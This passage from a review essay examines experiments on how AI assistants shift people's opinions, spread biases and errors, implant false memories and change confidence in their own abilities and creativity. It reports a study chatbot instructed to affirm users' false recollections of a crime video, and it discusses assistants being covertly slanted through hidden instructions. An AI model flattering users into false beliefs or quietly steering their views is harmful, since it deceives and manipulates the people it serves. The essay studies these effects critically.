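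A third possibility is selective attention, which psychologists call biased scanning. A person writing with one-sided suggestions spends several minutes thinking about one side's arguments, so those arguments come to mind first when they answer the survey. The writer only has to read the suggestions for this to happen, which would explain why people who rejected all of them still shifted their opinions. It would also explain why a warning after the writing failed, since people who learn that the suggestions were biased still lack the other side's arguments.

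Williams-Ceci also mentions cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having written something one doesn't believe. People may relieve it by changing their stated opinion. She describes this change as conscious, which is hard to reconcile with participants who insisted that the assistant had not influenced them.

On these results, information alone explains at most part of the shift, and selective attention fits the rest better than self-perception does. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, so this is only a judgement about which explanation fits best. The mechanism would affect how long the shift lasts. Arguments that are merely fresh in people's minds should lose their advantage fairly soon, but the shift could persist if people have drawn a conclusion about what they believe.

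An assistant's wording can also affect how a writer judges another person. In an experiment described in the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked*, participants wrote about a job candidate called Jennifer or John with the help of AI suggestions, then proposed a salary. When the suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, a stereotypically female trait, participants offered Jennifer significantly less than John. When the suggestions stressed analytical ability and confidence, the gap largely disappeared. The researchers attribute this to the words participants used as they wrote, although reading those words might have had the same effect.

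### Repeating an AI's mistakes

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people adopt an AI's errors, which the death penalty experiments couldn't show because opinions on the death penalty have no correct answer. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light meant that the patient had the disease; for the other half, more light cells than dark did. A simulated AI labelled each image. It was right about most images but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells, which were somewhat harder to judge.

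In an experiment with 199 people, participants who saw an AI's labels misclassified 35% of the images with a 40/60 split of dark and light cells, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the labels were removed, the group that had used the AI still misclassified 18% of these images, compared with 5% in the other group. Their answers were also biased in the same direction as the AI on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a type on which the AI had never advised them.

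In a further experiment with 197 people, practising alone first did not protect them from the AI's errors. People who practised first misclassified 7% of the critical images on their own and 37% once the AI's labels appeared. The group that began with the AI misclassified 37% with its labels and then 33% without them. Most participants (81%) said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, so noticing that an AI makes mistakes is evidently not enough to stop people from adopting them.

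Vicente and Matute consider two possible reasons why participants made errors once they no longer had the AI. Participants may have needed time to start examining the images closely again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The results on the new images support the second explanation, because people who were merely slow to pay attention would have had no reason to lean in the AI's direction. A participant who trusted the AI could reasonably have decided that they had misunderstood the original rule.

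*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes the influence as long-term, but its experiments don't support that description. The unassisted images came immediately after the assisted ones. The results clearly show carryover, but whether any of it would last until the next day is unknown.

### Bias that travels from people to AI and back

An AI can also pick up a bias from people and pass it on in a stronger form. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 50 participants saw groups of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

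The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If the training answers contain little information about the faces, the safest guess is the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this with two artificial sets of answers that had the same three-point slant. A classifier trained on otherwise accurate answers reproduced the slant, while one trained on otherwise random answers called every group sad.

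New participants then judged 300 groups of faces, each time giving their own answer before seeing the classifier's. They answered "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the AI, 51% in the first block of trials with it, and 61% in the last. Because they answered first, they could not have been copying the classifier, and had instead learned its bias during the session.

People who saw other people's answers showed no such change. However, those answers were less slanted than the AI's, and participants also knew that they came from humans. To separate these two effects, Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels for two more groups. Bias grew to about 55% in both, so the stronger slant and the belief that an AI was answering both played a part. The label mattered most for whether people changed their answers immediately. When participants disagreed with human answers, they changed their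 own 11% of the time if they knew the source was human and 32% if they thought it was an AI.

Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, although they followed it for only one round, from people to the AI and on to new people. They did not train a second AI on the newly biased group to see whether the bias kept growing. The AI was also present throughout the face judgements, so this part of the study could not show whether the bias carried over to judgements made without it, and they leave open how long the bias lasts.

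Working with an accurate AI also improves people's own judgement. In another of their experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, they reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After working with one that overestimated by 25 points, they increased their own overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

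Later research with a language model found a similar two-way effect. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model*, participants chose traits for men and women, first alone and then with AI recommendations. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote a short character description to justify each recommendation. Recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged stereotypes reversed the pattern. This extends the evidence beyond judgments of faces and dots, but the study only compared people's choices with and without the AI, so it didn't test whether the effect continues after they stop using it.

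### False memories after a chatbot interview

The best evidence that people can keep an AI's errors after a session comes from research on memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

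One group answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot. A third group talked to a chatbot that used a language model and had instructions to agree with every answer. If a participant confirmed that there was a camera, this chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. A fourth group answered no questions before the memory test. The table gives the average share of the five false details that participants in each group remembered as real.

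| | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that false memories in the last group stayed constant over the week. But the gap between that group and the people who had no interview shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 points, so 64% of the effect remained. As in the misconceptions experiment described earlier, the gap shrank because the comparison group changed. Its members made more mistakes after a week, probably because their memory of the video had faded.

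Comparing the language model with the scripted chatbot, which asked the same questions without agreeing or elaborating, better isolates the effect of the model's encouragement. The gap between them was 9.6 points immediately and 8.4 points a week later, so 88% of it remained. Both ratios are rough because the 200 participants were divided among four groups. After a week, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people who had no interview, while the other two interviewed groups no longer differed significantly from the no-interview group.

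Several of the same researchers later found the effect in a more ordinary setting. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a 180-person experiment on chatbots that slipped small pieces of misinformation into a conversation. The misinformation again produced false memories. Participants had read only one article on the subject, whereas people normally draw on several sources and can check the points that matter to them, as PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* points out. The experiment tested only immediate recall, so the one-week result has yet to be repeated.

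### Accepting corrections without learning to judge

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether talking with an AI that is nearly always right teaches people to spot false news for themselves. Over four weeks, 67 people attended three sessions. In each session, they first judged four news items alone, two of which were fake. Each item was a headline with a picture. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer with the help of web searches. Finally, they judged new items alone.

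The chatbot persuaded participants who had started with a wrong answer to change it in 81% of conversations, and accuracy on the discussed items rose by 21 points on average. But participants did not get better at judging new items. Their accuracy straight after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

Rani and colleagues interpret this as growing dependence on the AI, but the study can't establish that because it had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot. Participants might have become tired or careless anyway. Of the 105 people who enrolled, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

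Judgements made at the start of each session, before people used the AI that day, are a better test of lasting change. They fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise, so the data are compatible with a substantial loss, no change or a slight improvement. Rani and colleagues suggest that part of the larger decline in judgements at the end of each session came from short-lived dependence or fatigue, from which people recovered before the next session. That is plausible, but they do not report testing whether the two declines differ.

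This result differs from that of the dots experiment, in which people became more accurate by working with an accurate algorithm, possibly because the tasks were different. In the dots experiment, participants made the same kind of estimate dozens of times and could absorb a pattern from the AI's answers. The pattern in the diagnosis experiment was just as easy to absorb, although it was wrong. In the headline experiment, participants discussed only four items per session, and knowing that one headline is false is little help in judging the next.

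The way the chatbot taught may matter too. In an exploratory analysis, participants did better on later fake items when their chatbot had asked guiding questions (correlation 0.29). Rani and colleagues examined many teaching strategies, so one correlation just below the significance threshold is little more than a lead for further research.

### Planted bias and the bias of real assistants

In most of these experiments, researchers built a strong bias into the AI. Of the full sentences that the social media assistant suggested, 86% supported its assigned side. When writers argued firmly for the opposite view, the model's suggestions tended to shift to their side, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such instructions, an assistant may reinforce people's existing views more than it changes them. The diagnosis AI was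 wrong about every image of one type, and the police chatbot was instructed to endorse false details, so the results of those two studies may not apply to everyday assistants either.

Glickman and Sharot ran an experiment that avoids this objection because they did not alter the AI. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all ethnicities hold about 44% of these jobs. One hundred participants looked at six faces at a time and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the AI's images and 38% afterwards. In a separate group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

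This experiment shows that an off-the-shelf image generator can shift people's judgements with images shown for only a second and a half. But participants could guess what the researchers expected more easily than in the other experiments, because they answered the same question about financial managers before and after seeing pictures of them. The researchers also chose an occupation for which they expected the generator to be biased.

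Laboratory studies may also understate the influence because they expose people to the AI so briefly. The social media task took about six minutes, whereas someone who writes emails and reports with an assistant may see its suggestions every day for years. In the face experiment, bias kept growing over six blocks of trials. It is not known whether weak biases add up in the same way over months. They could equally level off or cancel out across different assistants.

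In reply, Naaman told Science News that to change the result of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." A small average shift could matter if millions of people use the same model. But the shift would have to last until election day and affect how people vote, and the co-writing experiments measured neither.

The objection is much weaker if someone slants an assistant on purpose. In Scientific American, Naaman called bias explicitly built into AI products "a very plausible scenario". Whoever controls an assistant could add such bias as the researchers did, with a few hidden sentences of instruction, and most users would probably find the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

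## Does AI help distort people's judgement of their own ability?

People who work with an AI tend to overestimate how well they did, but there is less evidence that AI makes them overconfident in general. Evidence is mixed on whether they also credit themselves with the AI's ability, and so come to believe that they personally know more or can do more. There is hardly any evidence that they stay overconfident when they later work alone.

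### Estimates, ratings and "I don't know"

Comparing people's estimated scores with their actual ones doesn't reveal whether they know which of their answers are wrong, so researchers also ask for a confidence rating after each question. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer four questions, get two right, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100:

| | Ratings for the two right answers | Ratings for the two wrong answers | Average rating | Share correct |
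|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95, 85 | 75, 65 | 80 | 50% |
| Ben | 90, 70 | 85, 75 | 80 | 50% |

Ana and Ben are both overconfident by 30 points. But Ana was surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones, so she would know which answers to check, and Ben would not. Researchers measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Each person has four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ana rated the right answer higher in all four, so her AUC is 1. Ben did so in two, so his is 0.5, no better than chance.

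Researchers can also let people decline to answer. If a right answer earns ten cents, a wrong one costs ten cents and "I don't know" costs nothing, people gain money on average by answering only when their chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who answers when their chance is lower is either overconfident or likes to guess, so this measure works best alongside confidence ratings.

### The idea began with internet search

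The worry that people confuse a tool's knowledge with their own is older than chatbots. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments on internet search. Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge* describes the first, in which about 200 Americans considered questions such as "How does a zipper work?" Half looked up the answers online, and half used no outside sources. Those who had searched then rated themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated subjects than the others did.

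Reading about zippers does not teach people about those other subjects, so Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content read, and it appeared even after searches that found nothing. Participants who had searched also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the new questions, which suggests that they were rating their own knowledge rather than what they could look up.

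Later results mostly agree. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found in four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes work by Adrian Ward, who argues that Google is so seamless that "searching feels like thinking". But *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge.

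The effect could be stronger with a chatbot than with a search engine, because a chatbot gives one finished answer, while a search might turn up sources that disagree. It could also be weaker, because an answer written entirely by a chatbot is harder to mistake for one's own memory.

### Overrating work done with AI

The best-known study of AI and self-assessment is *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In it, 246 people worked on 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with a ChatGPT window beside the problems. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem before answering.

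Participants who used ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate of 3.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who attempted the same problems without help averaged 9.5, so using ChatGPT probably improved participants' scores. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the participants who used it.

AI may not have caused all of that error. Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT, about two more than the unaided average. If they were typical of the earlier sample, they would have overestimated themselves by roughly two problems even without AI, and AI would account for only the remaining one or two problems of error.

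Doing the task also barely changed participants' estimates. They predicted 16.0 correct answers with AI beforehand and estimated 16.5 afterwards. They also predicted that ChatGPT alone would solve 16.5 problems, almost three more than it did. Much of the overestimate could therefore come from overrating ChatGPT. Someone who copies answers from a system they believe is right 80% of the time will expect to be right about 80% of the time, whatever they think of their own logical ability.

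The first experiment had no group working without AI at the same time. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment, with 452 people, that compared one group using AI with one working without it. The researchers offered a bonus to anyone who estimated their own score correctly. As in the first experiment, people using AI scored higher than people without it and overestimated their scores. The bonus makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the overestimates. The AI group's confidence also did little to separate their right answers from their wrong ones (a low AUC), because they were confident in both.

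Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants copied the question into the chat and accepted the answer. They rarely sent more than one prompt per question. Someone who works through a logic problem notices where they get stuck, which warns them that their answer may be wrong. Reading a fluent explanation gives much less warning. The researchers suggest that sending several prompts per question might improve people's self-assessment, but they did not test this.

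Fernandes and colleagues found that people who reported more technical understanding of AI were more confident in their answers but worse at estimating their scores. This is only a correlation, and participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire after the task. People who generally think highly of themselves would tend to claim both more knowledge of AI and more correct answers, so the finding doesn't establish that teaching people about AI would make them overconfident.

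Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of low performers to overestimate themselves more than high performers do, disappeared when people used AI. In their raw averages, the lowest-scoring 110 people still overestimated themselves by 4.5 problems and the top 22 by only 1.7. But grouping people by score creates some of this difference automatically, through regression to the mean. People who solved 16 of 20 problems also can't overestimate themselves by more than four. The conclusion that the effect disappeared comes from a statistical model that can allow for such limits, so it is less direct than the finding that people overestimated their scores on average.

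*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, a 2025 pilot study, reports much larger errors. The gap between believed and actual correctness rose from 9.5 percentage points on the first problem to 80.8 on one that only 13% of people solved. However, the beliefs came from people who had used AI, while the 13% covers everyone who attempted the problem, so the gap doesn't measure how far AI users misjudged their own answers.

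### Confident answers when the AI is wrong

In the LSAT experiments, ChatGPT was right about two thirds of the time. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what happens when an AI is nearly always wrong. Across five experiments, they asked a total of 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer.

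When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI, they declined between 1% and 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results, and the share of questions they declined still fell from 35% to 1%.

The researchers measured confidence in only one of the larger experiments, which had 812 participants. Without AI or money at stake, participants rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and answered 28% of the questions correctly. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9, and they answered 10% correctly. If the ratings are read as percentages, average confidence nearly matched accuracy when people worked alone, but exceeded it by about 66 points when they had AI.

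Participants also rated their confidence when they answered "I don't know", so part of the rise in confidence could come from fewer people giving that answer. But even if every such rating had been zero, the unaided group's other answers would have averaged only about 36.

Press coverage made the results look more uniform than they were. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. No single group of participants produced all three results. The fall from 44% to 3% comes from one experiment, the accuracy figures combine several, and the confidence figures come from an experiment in which "I don't know" responses fell from 17% to 1%. The direction of the changes was the same throughout.

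Financial incentives made people slightly more careful. In three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that measured confidence, these participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the incentive, and their share of correct answers with AI rose from 10% to 17%. They still declined to answer only 2% of the questions. On these averages, a participant with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for one without it. In the next experiment, the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, and the share of "I don't know" responses with AI rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people without AI.

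Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing the tool was unreliable. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone used to such models had reason to trust the advice. A more telling result is that the AI group gave fewer correct answers than people working alone, so some participants must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, in favour of the AI's. No one has tested whether people become equally unwilling to say "I don't know" when an AI is usually right.

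### Who gets the credit

People can be confident in an AI's answer without being confident in their own ability. A participant who is 76% sure of a uniform's colour may simply trust the AI on films. To find out whether people credit themselves with the AI's ability, researchers have to ask them what they think they could do without it.

Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many problems in an LSAT task they could solve without AI. The average estimate was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 afterwards. Their average estimate of how many ChatGPT could solve alone rose from 16.5 to 17.7. Participants seem to have given ChatGPT the credit and kept the same opinion of their own ability.

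This evidence is useful but limited, because people may have remembered their first answer and repeated it. Also, no group worked without AI to show how estimates change after 20 hard problems. If people working alone would have lowered their estimates, an unchanged estimate could mean that the AI slightly raised people's view of their own ability.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* tested the same question on a different task, in a preregistered experiment with random assignment. Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo and two Microsoft researchers asked 300 people to plan four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment open day, a camping trip and a dinner party. For the second and third events, 146 participants received a plan written by ChatGPT, and the other 154 received no advice. Before and after planning each event, participants rated their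 confidence in planning it from 1 to 7.

After planning, people who had received advice were on average as confident in themselves as people who had not (p = .999). The researchers nevertheless conclude that advice boosts self-confidence, because people's ratings afterwards followed their ratings beforehand less closely if they had received advice. A one-unit difference beforehand went with a difference of 0.79 afterwards among people without advice and 0.68 among people with it (p = .042). Since the averages were equal, this means that advice tended to raise the ratings of people who had started out unsure and lower those of people who had started out confident. That could be a real effect, but it isn't a general boost. Confidence in the AI was clearly higher on average among people who had received advice.

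Letting people choose whether to get AI advice can also produce misleading results. In an earlier experiment, 200 people could request the advice or decline it. Among those who requested it, the more confident wrote less complete plans, which suggested that AI had disrupted their self-assessment. When the researchers assigned advice at random, it had no detectable effect on the link between confidence and completeness. The earlier pattern may therefore have come from differences between people who ask for advice and people who don't.

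So far, people appear to take credit for a tool's knowledge more readily after searching the internet than after using generative AI. But the search experiments were about general knowledge, while the AI experiments were about performance on a task where people could plainly see ChatGPT's contribution. A closer comparison would have people ask a chatbot how a zipper works and then rate their understanding of unrelated subjects.

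### Confidence without the AI

The event-planning experiment also tested whether advice affected people's self-confidence afterwards. Nobody received advice on the first or fourth event, so the researchers compared how confident people felt before each. Self-confidence fell slightly between the two in both groups, and receiving advice in between made no difference to the fall (interaction p = .997).

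A p-value of .997 means that the two groups' confidence changed by almost exactly the same amount, not that there is a 99.7% chance that advice has no effect. If people's ratings before the first and fourth events correlated at 0.7, a plausible figure for repeated ratings, the 95% interval for the difference would extend a little under 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large immediate carryover, but it could have missed a small one.

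The experiment also can't show whether a boost in self-confidence would have lasted, because advice didn't raise average self-confidence even while people were using it. Participants received advice on only two events, as fixed text without the praise that can inflate people's confidence in a conversation. Months of daily use might have a different effect.

The events were also quite different from one another. Planning a camping trip with AI might make someone feel better prepared for another camping trip, but not for recruiting staff. Colombatto and colleagues propose varying how similar the tasks are to find out when confidence carries over from one to another.

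Finally, people can become overconfident without rating their own ability any higher. This happens if their skills decline while they feel as capable as before.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants practised with or without AI and then predicted their scores on a final test. The researchers subtracted each prediction from the actual score, on a scale from −6 to 6. All five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.93 items for people who had practised without AI and 0.53 for those who had practised with ordinary AI help. The other three groups had AI with added feedback, rewards or both. The five groups did not differ significantly overall (p = .219). Practice with AI also did not clearly affect people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUC, which measured this ability, was 0.70 with ordinary AI help and 0.75 without AI.

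The overall test can miss a difference between two groups. The 0.40-item gap between ordinary AI help and no AI has a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.78, calculated from the reported averages and spreads. This is one of ten comparisons between the five groups, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If it is real, practice with AI raised people's predictions relative to their scores, which in this case made the predictions more accurate.

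## How does AI change people's belief in their own creativity?

People rate their creative ability higher after seeing work they believe an AI made than after seeing the same work credited to a person. Creating something with AI doesn't seem to have this effect. In several small experiments, people believed less in their own creativity afterward, and in others their belief didn't change. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions people answered minutes later.

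### Seeing work credited to an AI

The evidence on seeing work made by AI comes mainly from *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025), which reports eleven experiments with 6,801 people. In one, 400 people read a joke about the antidepressant Lexapro. The researchers told half of them that a generative AI had written it and the other half that another survey participant had. Everyone then rated how much they believed they could have come up with a better joke, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.71 among people told that an AI wrote the joke and 3.24 among those told that a person did.

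The pattern was the same for a pencil drawing, a poem, a short story and a cartoon caption. Readers of the poem, a little-known work by Robert Frost, were more confident that they could improve on it when they thought an AI had written it (3.74) than when they thought another participant had (2.91).

Reich and Teeny explain this through social comparison, the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea that people judge their abilities by measuring themselves against others. Someone who reads a joke first takes its author as the person to compare themselves with, then picks out the relevant ability, in this case a sense of humour. Finally, they recall their general impression of how funny such an author is and judge themselves against it. Most people think AI is less creative than humans, so they compare themselves with a lower standard when the author is an AI, and rate themselves higher. The comparison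 only works if people see the AI as similar enough to themselves. Reich and Teeny argue that people do, because AI converses and produces human-like work.

If this account is right, people should gain the most confidence where they rate the AI's ability lowest. The table shows how much people's confidence and their ratings of ability differ between the AI and human labels, in standard deviations.

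| What participants saw | How much less able they thought the AI author was | How much more confident they were |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Story | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Caption, in a good or a poor version | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Story, in a second experiment | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Factual paragraph | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The most informative case is an experiment in which 802 people read either a story about rain or a short explanation of how it forms. Participants rated AI and human authors about equally good at explaining facts, and the author label made no difference to confidence among those who read the explanation (3.05 and 3.03). The story produced the usual gap. This supports the comparison account, although a story and an explanation also differ in other ways. For instance, people thought the explanation was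 much harder to improve on, whoever had written it.

The quality of the work affected people's confidence more than whether it was labelled as AI or human. Reich and Teeny showed people either a poor caption ("Back up, cat") or a good one, and confidence averaged 4.11 after the poor one and 2.71 after the good one. This difference was 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for the label. The two effects added together, so people were still less confident after a good caption by an AI than after a poor one by a human.

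The main experiments did not measure confidence beforehand or include a group that saw no work at all, so it is unclear whether the AI label raises confidence or the human label lowers it. If the human label causes most of the difference, scrolling through AI-made art mostly spares people a discouraging comparison rather than making them more confident.

### Was the confidence warranted?

In the cartoon experiment, 401 participants then wrote their own captions. Those who had seen a caption labelled as AI-written rated their own as funnier than the other participants rated theirs (3.52 against 3.16). Three raters who didn't know which label each participant had seen rated the two groups' captions about equally funny (1.92 against 1.98).

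Participants were therefore more confident, but their work was no better. This doesn't show that they were overconfident. If someone had underrated their own humour, the extra confidence would have made their view of it more accurate, and the experiment did not test whether participants could beat the caption they had seen.

Confidence can also be useful if it gets people to start writing. After reading the story, participants could write their own from the same outline for no extra pay. Of those who thought an AI had written the original, 23.5% were willing, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. Reich and Teeny suggest that teachers could show AI-written examples to students who are too unsure of themselves to begin a personal essay.

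A larger experiment casts doubt on that advice. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half were told that AI-powered marketing software had written the slogans, and half that a marketing professional had. At the end, the researchers invited everyone to suggest a slogan of their own. Roughly 26% did, and those told that AI had written the slogans were 3.4 percentage points less likely to suggest one. Most of that difference came from the Dutch sample. Being told that AI had written the slogans also made the task feel less meaningful, but only by about 0.07 standard deviations.

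Social comparison alone should have made participants more willing to offer their own slogans, because they had a low standard to compare themselves with. They rated the slogans lower when they thought AI had written them, and trusted AI less to write a good one. Nikolova and colleagues did not ask how confident participants felt, so confidence may have risen while willingness fell. The researchers suggest that people may see less need for a human contribution once a machine has done the creative part, in which case someone could feel able to write a better slogan and still see no point in offering it.

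The two experiments also used different measures. Reich and Teeny counted people who agreed to do a writing exercise, whereas Nikolova and colleagues counted people who produced a slogan. The human author was a fellow survey participant in one experiment and a professional in the other. Nikolova and colleagues also describe an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which people copied out about 19% more words after reading a story labelled as ChatGPT's. Copying requires no creative confidence, so this result doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that an AI label doesn't always affect effort in the same way.

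### Creating with AI

People who make something with AI may have to decide how much of the result is their own. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* describes an experiment in which 36 students from various disciplines sketched a research laboratory. They worked without outside help for 30 minutes, then revised their sketches for up to 30 more. While revising, half generated images with DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, and half looked for ideas on ArchDaily, a website of real buildings. The students rated their creative self-efficacy on a five-point scale after each phase.

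| | After the first sketch | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| General belief, AI group | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| General belief, ArchDaily group | 3.54 | 3.74 |
| Belief about this task, AI group | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Belief about this task, ArchDaily group | 3.47 | 3.86 |

The AI group's general creative self-efficacy fell by 0.22 points, while the ArchDaily group's rose by 0.20. The difference-in-differences is −0.43 points, or −0.543 standard deviations (95% interval −1.068 to −0.017). The paper attributes the effect mainly to the AI group's fall, but the ArchDaily group's rise contributed almost as much.

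The AI group also started higher, so some regression to the mean is likely. If the two ratings correlated at 0.7, the initial gap would shrink by about 0.08 points without any effect of AI. This shrinkage would explain only a small part of the 0.43 points, but the interval comes close to zero even before adjusting for it. After the revision, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = .562).

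Students who browsed the work of professional architects gained confidence, even though those architects set a high standard, so something other than comparison probably affected the AI group. The paper suggests several explanations. DALL-E 3 often failed to produce the specific building students had in mind, and frustration rose somewhat more in the AI group, though the difference wasn't significant. Working with a capable image generator may also have raised students' standard for what counts as creative, and they may have been unsure which design decisions were theirs.

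Frustration played a larger part in Zhang, Wang and Li's experiment, *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration* (2025). They taught 58 design students with no programming experience the basics of Processing, a programming language for visual art. The next day, the students had three hours to make an interactive poster on the theme of healing. Half could ask a Baidu chatbot to write code. That group's ratings fell on all four items of a creative self-efficacy scale. For example, confidence in using creativity to solve problems fell from 4.10 to 3.67 out of 5 (d = 0.65). The other group's ratings did not change significantly on any item.

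The chatbot's code often failed, and the students knew too little to fix it. Two could not hand in a finished poster, another called the AI "useless", and heart-rate measurements indicated more stress in the AI group. Experts rated the AI group's posters as less creative. Losing some confidence was a reasonable response to these problems, and students might have reacted the same way to any unreliable software. Models that write working code more often could produce a different result.

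The statistics also call for some caution. Zhang and colleagues tested the change in self-efficacy within each group but did not report a test comparing the two groups' changes. On the item about finding new ways to solve problems, the AI group fell by 0.44 points and the other group rose by 0.03, so that difference might well have been significant. The paper also reports a significant difference in the posters' total scores, but the averages it gives are too close together for that, given their spreads.

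Two more studies point towards a fall in people's belief in their own creativity. In an experiment with 82 people by Endres, Schöttl and Baisch (2026), *When AI Sparks Less*, using generative AI reduced people's motivation to do the task for its own sake and lowered their ratings of their subject knowledge and creative skills, but did not change their ratings of their performance. Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026), in *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, had 35 user-experience design students generate 214 concepts, some with ChatGPT and some without. The researchers report that students were less mentally engaged when using ChatGPT. They also report a "possible" decrease in creative confidence, which they would like to see tested over a longer period.

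*AI-assisted design synthesis and human creativity in engineering education* (Tsakalerou, Akhmadi and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in creative self-efficacy in engineering teams, either with or without ChatGPT (p > .20). The small teams had 45 minutes to build a catapult out of craft sticks, rubber bands and a spoon. Seven teams could use ChatGPT and five could not. Yet only two of the seven ChatGPT teams said that their catapult worked well, compared with all five of the others.

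Tsakalerou and colleagues suggest that AI may have hidden the weaker results from participants. This seems unlikely, because the participants themselves reported how well the catapults worked. They may have blamed the design or the materials instead. The experiment was also far too small to rule out a substantial fall. Even if every team had three members, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.95 standard deviations or more between the conditions.

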